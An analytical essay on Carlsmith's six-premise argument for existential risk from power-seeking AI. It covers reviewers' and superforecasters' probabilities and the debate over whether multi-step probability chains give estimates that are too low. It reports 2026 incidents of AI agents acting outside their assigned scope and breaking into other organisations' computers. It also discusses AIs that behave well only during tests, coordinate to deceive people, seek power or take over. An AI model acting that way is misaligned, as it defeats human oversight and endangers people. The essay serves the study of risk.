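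Carlsmith's essay mainly criticizes a different kind of increase, in which people raise their estimates after seeing something they had already predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he first tried one of the newer ones. Someone who gave the feasibility premise a 65 percent probability should multiply her total by about 1.5 when it comes true. If she had given it 95 percent, her total should rise by only about a twentieth. If she triples her estimate after seeing a new chatbot, she has either learned something about the later premises or never really believed her first number.

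Setting the first two premises to 1 and leaving the others alone can still give the wrong answer. Carlsmith's 40 percent for difficulty is an average over all the ways APS systems could arrive by 2070, and one of his reasons for hope was that 50 years is a long time to learn how to control an AI's objectives. Suppose he would have put difficulty at 50 percent if the systems arrived before 2040 and 30 percent if they arrived later, and thought the two equally likely. The total would then be about 12 percent for an early arrival and about 7 percent for a late one, instead of 10. An early arrival also raises the probabilities of damage and disempowerment, because it leaves decades before 2070 in which things can go wrong.

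How developers build the systems also matters. In 2021 Carlsmith thought developers might first train planners in simulated environments, perhaps by something like evolution, and then adapt them to particular tasks. Systems built from language models may be easier to control, because people can tell them what they want in ordinary words. In the 2023 essay he admits he had once failed to imagine simply talking to such an AI and being understood. But a system trained on a large part of the internet has also been trained on a great deal of text about power and about how people switch computers off.

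The premise about incentives can come true with or without a race between companies. If customers want planning systems but companies have time to test them, the estimate for difficulty need not change. If companies are racing each other, one of them is more likely to release a system it does not trust. The essay mentions that in the preceding months Google had gone into a "Code Red" over AI and the head of Microsoft had announced that a race was starting.

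### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

When Carlsmith wrote his report, he thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. The best evidence that this has changed comes from measurements of task length. Researchers time how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has grown from minutes to many hours in a few years.

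Success on long software tasks is good evidence of planning, since it is hard to finish a day's programming without making a plan and correcting it along the way. It is weaker evidence of advanced capability. The premise requires a system to beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, which is much harder than completing half of a set of software tasks with clear right answers. It is also little evidence of strategic awareness, because a system can repair a database without considering who controls it. But the feasibility premise allows more than 40 years for the missing abilities to be developed, so anyone who still gives it only 65 percent needs a reason to expect progress to stall for decades.

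The evidence for incentives is more direct, and it makes Carlsmith's 80 percent look too low. Customers now pay for agents that write software, operate computers and do office work. In 2021 Carlsmith thought the lack of such systems might be a clue to what the economy would need, but they are now on sale. Commercial success doesn't prove that customers need strategic awareness, since most of these agents work on limited tasks set by a person. This matters less under Carlsmith's broad definition of incentives, which also counts awareness that comes as a by-product.

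The evidence on damage is harder to interpret. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their assigned scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Bengio cited that summer's events when he said that AIs can escape containment. These cases show that an agent may gain access it was not given, even when no user has asked for anything malicious. However, the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and an agent that breaks its limits during a test has not yet been deployed.

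Whether an incident counts as evidence for the chain also depends on its cause. An agent is misaligned if it understands the limits of its task and ignores them to reach its goal, but it has made a mistake if it misunderstands them. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to tell the two apart. Even a clear case of misalignment would affect the estimate in two directions. It would raise the estimated chance of dangerous behaviour recurring, but it would also be one of the warnings that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to prevent larger disasters. How much the risk changes therefore depends on how companies and governments respond.

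The same incidents bear on the difficulty premise, because they happened at companies that had strong reasons to avoid them. But that premise compares safe systems with dangerous ones that look attractive, and a fault that developers find in time makes a system less attractive. The most worrying systems would be those that pass their tests and misbehave later. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which breaks Carlsmith's argument into slightly different claims, separately lists one precondition for this, namely that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test for such knowledge today. A system that has it could behave well only during tests, but the knowledge does not give it a reason to do so.

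That reason would have to come from instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith thought in 2021 was the strongest argument for expecting AI systems to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues in reply that the case for existential risk needs a stronger version of the thesis than its leading defences establish. For example, money is useful for almost any goal, but most people who want more of it do not rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over a country. A reader who accepts this objection might halve the figures for both damage and disempowerment, which would cut the updated total from about 10 percent to about 2.5 percent.

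An argument about concepts can make such a difference because there is so little evidence on the later premises. Researchers can measure feasibility, and sales figures provide some evidence about incentives. Incidents and laboratory tests give partial evidence on difficulty and damage. Disempowerment can be assessed only through analogies and arguments, since no AI system has come close to taking power from a whole society. The last premise is partly a question about values, because people could know every fact about a future run by AI and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. As the early premises approach certainty, the total depends increasingly on these judgements, so better evidence has raised the estimate without making it much more reliable.

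### What Carlsmith has published since 2023

In March 2023 Carlsmith released a version of the report less than half as long, written for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. In the shorter version's conclusion, he compares developing AI to building a second advanced species, perhaps much more powerful than our own, before we know whether we can control it.

In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than he thought the typical person at Anthropic was. He put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits, which is consistent with his 2022 estimate of "more than 10 percent" but no more precise,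 and he did not tie it to 2070.

The announcement also bears on the difficulty premise. One argument against Carlsmith's new job is that most of the risk comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, so better instructions would achieve little. The hard part is building a system that complies with even a simple instruction like "do not take over the world". Carlsmith has some sympathy with this argument, but he thinks even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what it was asked, as in the story of King Midas.

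In 2021 Carlsmith had warned that his worried friends might be distorting his judgement. Now he named pressures that could distort it in the opposite direction, including his new colleagues' views, his salary and his shares in the company.

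## What reviewers and superforecasters made of the same six premises

Between 2021 and 2023, 33 people put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from zero to more than 77 percent, so using the same premises did little to make them agree on the risk.

The experiment is rough partly because everyone was responding to a report that contained Carlsmith's numbers. Four of the first twelve people gave exactly his 80 percent for incentives, and one of them repeated his figures for three premises in a row. A reader who tried the exercise later admitted to having "hopelessly anchored" on the report. Anchoring pulls answers together, so people who hadn't seen his numbers would probably have differed even more.

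### The twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked for comments on a draft of the report, and in December 2021 Carlsmith published them as *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with a spreadsheet of each reviewer's numbers. He later added two more, for a total of twelve public reviews. Carlsmith told a reader that he and his colleagues had approached some reviewers because they expected them to be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. They did not prioritize mainstream machine-learning researchers. The average of the twelve is therefore weak evidence of what experts believe, but the differences between them are informative.

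The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, gave the highest, more than 77 percent. Six reviewers gave 3.5 percent or more and six gave 2 percent or less, so the median was about 3 percent, close to Carlsmith's 5 percent.

These are the answers of eight of the twelve, in percent:

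| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | more than 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
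| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Some of the stated totals differ from the product of the probabilities in their row. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Its three steps are that APS systems become possible, that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and that the dangerous ones cause a catastrophe. He gave these steps 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then made offhand estimates for all six steps and got 69 percent. His beliefs had not changed in between, so the eight-point difference comes from splitting the argument differently and from rounding. He considers both totals too low.

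Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent because he thought multiplying many steps makes the answer too low. Garfinkel kept his product of 0.4 percent, although he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also kept his product, and put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35 to 40 percent.

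### Where the reviewers part ways

Kokotajlo's product is about a hundred times Garfinkel's because moderate differences between their figures multiply, as they did in Bengio's formula. Kokotajlo's figure is 5 times as high for difficulty, 3.2 times for disempowerment, 2.6 times for feasibility and 1.8 times for damage, and slightly higher for the other two premises.

Thorstad's total, by contrast, depends almost entirely on his answers for difficulty and disempowerment. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40 percent for each and kept his other four figures, his total would have been 0.7 percent. He thought the report needed more of a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose its power permanently.

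The same two premises, difficulty and disempowerment, best separate the rest of the group. All five reviewers with totals of 9 percent or more gave at least 65 percent for difficulty and at least 50 percent for disempowerment. Of the four with totals of half a percent or less, none gave more than 40 percent for difficulty or more than 30 percent for disempowerment, though one left difficulty blank. The incentives premise separates them much less, since Garfinkel gave it the same 80 percent as Tarsney and Wallace.

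The numbers for damage and disempowerment reflect a disagreement about how people respond to warnings. Soares doubts there will be many warnings, because he thinks an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage would need to be only slightly more capable to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warnings they get. He argues that Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet governments still have not stopped researchers from making viruses more dangerous.

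Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling". But he thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps to threats of war against countries that ignored them, noting that the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong reaction. Soares conceded that such an event might be enough, but he did not expect it, because an AI able to kill 50 million people would probably be able to kill everyone. By the end of the exchange, the crux had shifted from how competent governments are to how suddenly AI systems become more capable, which is a more technical question and perhaps an easier one to study.

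The optimists picture many AI systems and owners keeping each other in check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the total probability at 0.5 percent, thought people could correct a misaligned system fairly easily unless AI abilities jumped suddenly or the systems coordinated to deceive people for a long time. One review compares misaligned AI to Amazon, a powerful company whose goals differ from humanity's but which society mostly manages to control. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI is not much more capable than everyone trying to control it, which is again the main point of disagreement.

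Two reviewers can also reach the same total for very different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave 2 percent. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to be possible by 2070, but was almost sure that they would do great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer thought they were nearly certain to become possible, but expected people to learn from small failures before a large one. If somebody built such systems tomorrow, Wallace's figures would imply a probability of about 17 percent, and the engineer's only 2.5 percent.

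### The superforecasters

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers were interested in AI risk but had no measured record as forecasters, so Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters, to put the same premises to 21 of them. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. The superforecasters read the report, wrote reviews and completed nearly the same survey, with an added question about whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed from the probability they would have given directly.

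The superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, median | Superforecasters, 2022, median | Superforecasters, 2023, median |
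|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Difficulty | 40 | 65 | 50 | 58 |
| Damage | 65 | 72.5 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 57 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 90 | 76.5 | 40 |
| Product of the six figures above | 5.1 | 14 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Stated total (median for the groups) | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The figures are percentages, and the reviewers' medians include Soares's six-step answers and leave out the few blanks.

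By 2023 the superforecasters' median probabilities for the first three premises (feasibility, incentives and difficulty) multiplied to twice Carlsmith's figure, while those for the last three (damage, disempowerment and catastrophe) multiplied to about a fiftieth of his. They expected powerful AI, expected people to want it, and thought it more likely than not that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, but they didn't expect humanity to lose control as a result.

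### Whether the product matches the direct answer

The superforecasters' 2023 medians multiply to 0.2 percent, lower than the 1 percent median of the totals they gave. In the other two groups, the product was higher than the median total. The reviewers' medians, for example, multiply to 14 percent, while their median total was 3 percent.

The product of the medians differs from the median total because it combines answers from different reviewers. Most of the less worried reviewers had one or two low answers, but on different premises. Wallace gave a low answer on feasibility, the engineer on damage and Garfinkel on difficulty. Each low answer reduced that reviewer's total but had little effect on the median for that premise. Depending on how the answers are spread, the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median total, so the gap doesn't show whether chains are biased.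 A fair test compares each person's product with the same person's direct estimate.

In 2022, more than half of the 21 superforecasters gave the product of their six figures, or something very close to it, as their total. Among the rest, the biggest gaps were where the total was higher than the product. One stated 15 percent when the six figures multiply to 0.4 percent, and another stated 5 percent when they multiply to 0.007 percent. These two may have trusted their overall judgement more than the chain. But both gave figures for the last premises that were low and close to their totals, so they may instead have entered overall probabilities where the survey asked for conditional ones, which would make their products too low.

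Answers to the last premise show either a similar confusion or a real disagreement. In 2022 nine superforecasters gave at least a 95 percent probability that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, and eight gave 20 percent or less. Very few were near the median of 76.5 percent. Some of the eight may believe that humans could live well without power, while others may have misread the question. One gave two alternative answers. When answers are this divided, the median can move a long way if a few people change their minds or join the group, and by 2023 it had fallen to 40 percent.

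Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about catastrophe without using the six premises. They gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work) would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6 percent chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these figures gives 2.4 percent.

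This is compatible with a total of 1 percent for the six premises, since it covers another 130 years and doesn't require any particular route to disaster. It fits badly with the 0.2 percent, because more than nine-tenths of the risk would then have to come after 2070 or by routes outside the chain. That is possible, but the superforecasters' own stated total is evidence against it. 1 percent is the better choice for anyone who wants a single number from the project.

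### Why high answers go together

The reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. Among the eleven who gave probabilities for all of the first five premises (the twelfth left one blank), eight of the ten pairs of premises have a positive rank correlation. The strongest correlations are between difficulty and disempowerment, at 0.86 (where 1 means identical rankings), and between incentives and damage, at 0.74. With eleven people, only the largest correlations deserve much attention.

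One reading is that the premises share a real cause. If AI systems gain abilities in sudden leaps, developers have less time to learn how to control them and governments have less time to react, so both difficulty and disempowerment become more likely. Someone who expects leaps would then be right to give both a high probability. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggested sudden progress and general incompetence as two such causes. He said he was thinking of revising his disempowerment figure because severe damage and full disempowerment might go together more than he had allowed. But he couldn't see why the technical ease of controlling an AI should depend on how well governments respond. He thought the more likely link between those two was that one group of people might be right about the whole subject.

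On the other reading, people begin with a conclusion and fill in the steps to fit it. Kokotajlo and Soares both trusted their overall view more than the product of their step probabilities, and Soares expected his conditional probabilities to rise on reflection. But Garfinkel was surprised by his total, which suggests he wasn't working backwards from a conclusion. Similarly, the reader who admitted to anchoring expected 65 to 85 percent but reached about 50.

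The superforecasters' answers from 2022 are evidence against a strong form of either reading. If everyone who thinks about AI chose probabilities for the steps to match a feeling about the total, or if views on one shared cause dominated the answers, the superforecasters' probabilities for different premises should tend to rise and fall together. Among the 20 who gave figures for the first five premises, about half of the ten correlations between pairs of premises are negative. Those who were surest about incentives tended to give lower probabilities to damage, the reverse of the pattern among the reviewers.

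The way Open Philanthropy found its reviewers is a likelier explanation for much of the pattern. It approached some of them because they were known optimists or pessimists, and people chosen for an extreme view of the total probability will tend to give high estimates for most premises or low estimates for most, whatever led them to that view. A shared cause may still play a part in the argument between Soares and Carlsmith, where both men name it, but the correlations alone do not prove a shared cause or bad faith.

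### What the exercise changed

After reading the superforecasters' reviews, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their numbers. He thought he should move some because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in his own. He didn't move further because their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters on questions that resolve decades from now, and he had already expected other thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He saw even less reason to defer on the last premise, which he regarded as largely a matter of ethics.

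Estimating the same premises can show where forecasters disagree. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI was coming, though their final estimate of 1 percent, against his 5 percent, might suggest otherwise. The disagreement is about disempowerment, and breaking the estimate into premises can't settle who is right about that. One side would need evidence or an argument that the other accepts.

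The numbers also date from 2022 and 2023. Neither Carlsmith nor Good Judgment appears to have put the six premises to forecasters again. Newer surveys mostly cover the timing and importance of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for AGI is 2050. When the surveys began, the superforecasters on the same panel most often expected AI to be the technology of the decade; by the eighth round, they most often expected it to be the technology of the century. The panel consists of different people answering different questions, but the change suggests that a new round on the six premises would produce higher figures for feasibility.

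If progress in AI made the feasibility and incentives premises certain and nothing else changed, the superforecasters' estimate would rise only from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent, because they had already given those premises 80 and 90 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent would roughly double, so the gap between the two estimates would widen in percentage points.

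## Nate Silver's six stages and the charge that chains give answers that are too low

Soares and Kokotajlo, the two most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, both thought that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an answer. The standard example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 post in which Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it the following year.

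### Six stages at 50 percent

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver thought Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a narrowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party's convention. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each stage. Six stages at 50 percent each multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2.

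By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. With two left, Silver's chain implied that his chance was at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 75 percent. This gap counts against the chain more than the original 2 percent does. Trump's success surprised many people, so a low forecast in August may have been reasonable. It is harder to defend the claim that he would still probably lose after getting that far.

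The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, though. His figures for the last two stages had to cover every way Trump might have passed the first four, including narrowly, with strong rivals close behind. In March the bettors knew how Trump had actually passed them. That knowledge could justify a higher probability, but if 25 percent was the right average over all those ways, the correct probability could reach 75 percent in at most one case out of three.

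Silver soon departed from the chain's estimate. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), he was giving Trump 12 or 13 percent in early January. Iowa and New Hampshire had not yet voted, so at least four of the six stages remained, and four steps at 50 percent give only about 6 percent.

### Silver's own account of the error

In May 2016 Silver published a long explanation of what had gone wrong, which he blamed mostly on the lack of a statistical model. Morris reports that the early figures were "subjective odds" turned into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. Silver had not built a model because the current nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too little history to base one on. Morris doubts that a model based on so few races would have done much better.

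According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver called his early forecasts overconfident and denied that he had merely been unlucky. He traced the error to an earlier one. Before the 2012 election, he had criticised experts for being too sure that Herman Cain, a businessman who had never held political office, could not win the nomination. Cain dropped out a month later. Silver thought he had "over-learned" the lesson and so became too sure that Trump would not win. He warned that commentators might now overcorrect and take the next unlikely candidate too seriously.

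Silver also suggested that 10 to 12 percent would have been a better starting figure. A reader's comment on Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explains where this came from. Silver counted six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, none of whom had won. If a forecaster first treats every possible success rate as equally likely and then sees n failures in a row, she should put the probability of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). That is 12.5 percent after six failures and 10 percent after eight.

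Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who also forecasts elections, distrusted this revision because he thought the new number was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have published it if Trump had lost. The reader who explained the calculation pointed out that the field had about 16 candidates, so Silver could just as well have started from 1 in 16 and ended up near his original figure. The revised estimate replaces six guesses about stages with two, one about which candidates resemble Trump and one about where to start, so it doesn't show how far off the chain was.

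### The three faults

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists several stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He objected that this can make almost anything look improbable, including things that then happen. He called it "a doomed methodology" and advised against using it at all. Arbital attributes the low answers mainly to three faults.

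Forecasters tend not to adjust the later steps enough for the success of the earlier ones. Silver certainly knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but he was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, and not a Trump who had already won a series of votes. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that a candidate is weak and has a 40 percent chance at each stage. She gives a 10 percent probability to his being strong, with a 90 percent chance at each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. If she uses 45 percent for all six stages, she gets 0.8 percent. The correct total is

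0.9 × 0.4⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.057,

or 5.7 percent, which is about seven times as high. A candidate who passes four stages is probably a strong one, because most weak ones would have failed by then. His chance of passing the last two is therefore 64 percent, and not the 20 percent that she would get from 0.45 × 0.45. This forecaster could say 6 percent in August and 64 percent in March without having made any mistake.

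People are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 1, and the cost of this grows with the number of steps:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12.5 percent | 1.6 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 51 percent | 26 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 73 percent | 53 percent | 35 percent |
| 99 percent | 97 percent | 94 percent | 90 percent |

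If six steps are each 99 percent likely, all six together are nearly certain, but a cautious forecaster who never goes above 90 percent for any step will give them little better than an even chance. Arbital estimates that the markets' 75 percent in March 2016 corresponded to roughly an 80 percent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that he would then get through the convention. Without the markets, those figures would have sounded overconfident. Readers who know the research on overconfidence or the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to mislead, because they have learned to distrust high numbers and detailed stories.

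Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* applies this point to Carlsmith. Soares argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the format. This is weak evidence for his worry, since many answers would lie between 1.6 and 12.5 percent. Carlsmith also went as high as 95 percent for one premise and 80 percent for another. But his report doesn't show whether he would have chosen 65 percent for damage if he had not been estimating it as the fourth of six premises.

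The remaining fault is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth. If Silver had allowed an even chance of avoiding that fight, his total would have risen only from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Yudkowsky did not think this fault was critical in Silver's case, but it could matter more for AI. If half of the risk came by routes outside Carlsmith's six premises, his estimate would have to rise from 5 percent to 10. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says he does not believe the share is close to half, because almost any story in which AI takes power includes great damage, a loss of human control and strong reasons to build the systems.

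### Whether the chain is to blame

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities cannot by itself make an answer too low. Some defenders of the method joke about a "multiple-stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule is false. The forecaster in the example could have used six stages and reached the correct answer of 5.7 percent by multiplying probabilities of 45, 50, 58, 68, 77 and 83 percent. Each probability is higher than the last because every success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong.

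This reply is correct, but it addresses only the claim that the arithmetic is wrong. Yudkowsky's charge is that people find it very hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row and to change their minds as much as they would if it really happened. If he is right, most people can't supply the six conditional probabilities the method needs.

Silver's failure is also a single case, and an event with a probability of 2 percent still happens one time in fifty. Trump's victory favours a forecaster who had given it 12 percent over Silver by a factor of six, which is useful evidence but not enough to condemn a method. The case was not chosen at random either, since it drew attention because the forecast failed. Silver compared Trump with Cain and with Michele Bachmann, whose early support had collapsed in 2011. A six-stage chain that gave either of them 2 percent would have looked sensible,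 and nobody would have cited it as an example of a fallacy.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman had listed everything that might go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each problem. In March 2016, he went through the charges one at a time in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

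He answered that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, the company storing the bodies would almost certainly fail if society collapsed, so his figure for the company covered only the chance that it would fail while society survived. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and he considered this a real reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he had tried to imagine it. For instance, he gave a low probability to the danger that reviving someone as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers.

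Kaufman said he had looked for missing routes and found none that mattered. Doctors might repair the frozen body instead of simulating the brain, but the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic that he put the chance of this below 0.1 percent. He conceded more on middling probabilities. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He later corrected this, but Yudkowsky still called the result a trick. Kaufman also did not accept that he was a sceptic padding the list with obstacles. He had wanted cryonics to work, and he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before he did the sums.

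Kaufman answers the general charge by arguing that two failures are too few to judge a common method. He notes that businesses use chains all the time to predict how many people who see an advertisement will click on it, fill in a form and pay. He says these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. But such a business usually has thousands of visitors and can measure each step. Yudkowsky could accept that chains work when people know the conditional probabilities, as they do in Kaufman's example. The example is little evidence that chains work for steps nobody has ever observed.

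### Carlsmith's answer and his shorter chain

Carlsmith knew of the charge when he published his report. He accepts that conditioning is hard and that extra premises may lower the answer. His main reply is that when an argument has few premises, it can be easy to overlook how much it requires. An AI catastrophe still requires powerful systems to exist, people to deploy them and attempts at control to fail, but someone who estimates its chance in one step does not have to consider these separately. He adds that a bias in one method does not show that another is better, and that some outcomes do have many requirements.

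As a check, Carlsmith put his own numbers on the three-step version that Soares later used. He gave 65 percent to feasibility, 35 percent to difficulty and 20 percent to the dangerous systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 percent, close to the total from his longer version. He lowered difficulty from 40 to 35 percent because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

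If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter chain should have given a higher one. But the test is weak, because Carlsmith already knew the answer from the longer chain and was trying to be consistent. He says he had got used to thinking in six premises. Readers who had never seen the longer version would provide a better test.

Carlsmith also reversed the premises and asked how likely each one was to be false, which gave a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that the reversal removes none of the bias he had in mind, because one false premise is enough for safety. Someone who gives each of six premises a 50 percent chance will get a survival probability of 63 in 64. Carlsmith explained that he had meant the reversal to address a different bias, the feeling that a lower number is always more sceptical.

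In the same exchange he proposed a standard for deciding how many steps a chain should have. If someone predicts that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, the prediction consists of separate unlikely events, and a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. If one hidden fact connects the steps, it should become a step of its own. For Trump, that fact might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. The forecaster would estimate how likely this was, work out Trump's chances with and without it, weight each by its probability, and add the results, as in the example with the weak and strong candidates. This is sound advice, but it depends on knowing which hidden fact to look for, and in August 2015 Silver might also have dismissed the possibility that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

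### A recent chain of five steps

The same dispute continues over newer estimates. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the probability of extinction or a permanent loss of human control from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him at length. The estimate has five steps:

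- People build superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans (90 percent).
- Ordinary training does not make them safe (30 percent).
- Better methods of alignment fail too (30 percent).
- People do not shut the systems down after a near miss (40 percent).
- The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone (80 percent).

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had assumed at each step that the earlier defences had failed, and the next one still seemed to have a good chance of working. He thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who passes three stages is very likely to pass the rest.

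Harms replies that a person can call an estimate conditional without having imagined the condition. If ordinary training has failed, the problem has proved harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, so the better methods are also more likely to fail. If he raised those methods' chance of failure from 30 to 50 percent, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down from 40 to 60 percent, these modest changes would raise his total from 2.6 to about 6.5 percent. But Harms does not prove that the changes are needed, since a first failure might also frighten developers into taking more care.

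Harms particularly objects to taking "the outside view" on each step, which means choosing a moderate figure because the subject is uncertain. He imagines someone estimating whether humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. She knows nothing about the year 2093, so she gives survival a 99 percent chance in that year, as in every other. Together her numbers imply a 63 percent probability of doom by the end of the hundred years, although she had no reason for any of them. Choosing moderate figures can therefore make catastrophe look likely as well as improbable.

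### Survival as a chain

Soares believes that Carlsmith should have broken survival into steps rather than catastrophe. He suggests that to survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and researchers who take safety seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares says that the numbers are not his own and only illustrate a chain for survival. With six requirements at 80 percent each, the probability of survival would be 26 percent and that of catastrophe 74 percent.

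A person who gives 80 percent to each of six steps towards catastrophe also gets 26 percent, now as the chance of catastrophe. She can't keep both answers, because together they leave a 48 percent chance that humanity neither suffers a catastrophe nor avoids one. Some of her twelve numbers must be wrong, or some of the steps must be unnecessary.

In reply, Carlsmith questions whether survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. He points out that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy problem. Suppose there is a 22.5 percent chance that all three conditions are met, that meeting them guarantees survival, and that survival still has a 40 percent chance if one or more fails. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4 = 53.5 percent. Omitted routes matter as much in chains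 for survival as in the chains for catastrophe where critics look for them.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argued that survival requires several things to go right, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent. Humanity would need a workable strategy for deploying AGI, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations able to handle the deployment safely. If all three are necessary and each has a conditional probability below about 46 percent, the chance of ruin exceeds 90 percent. Soares and Carlsmith then disagree about whether one failure is enough to cause ruin or whether people could still correct it.

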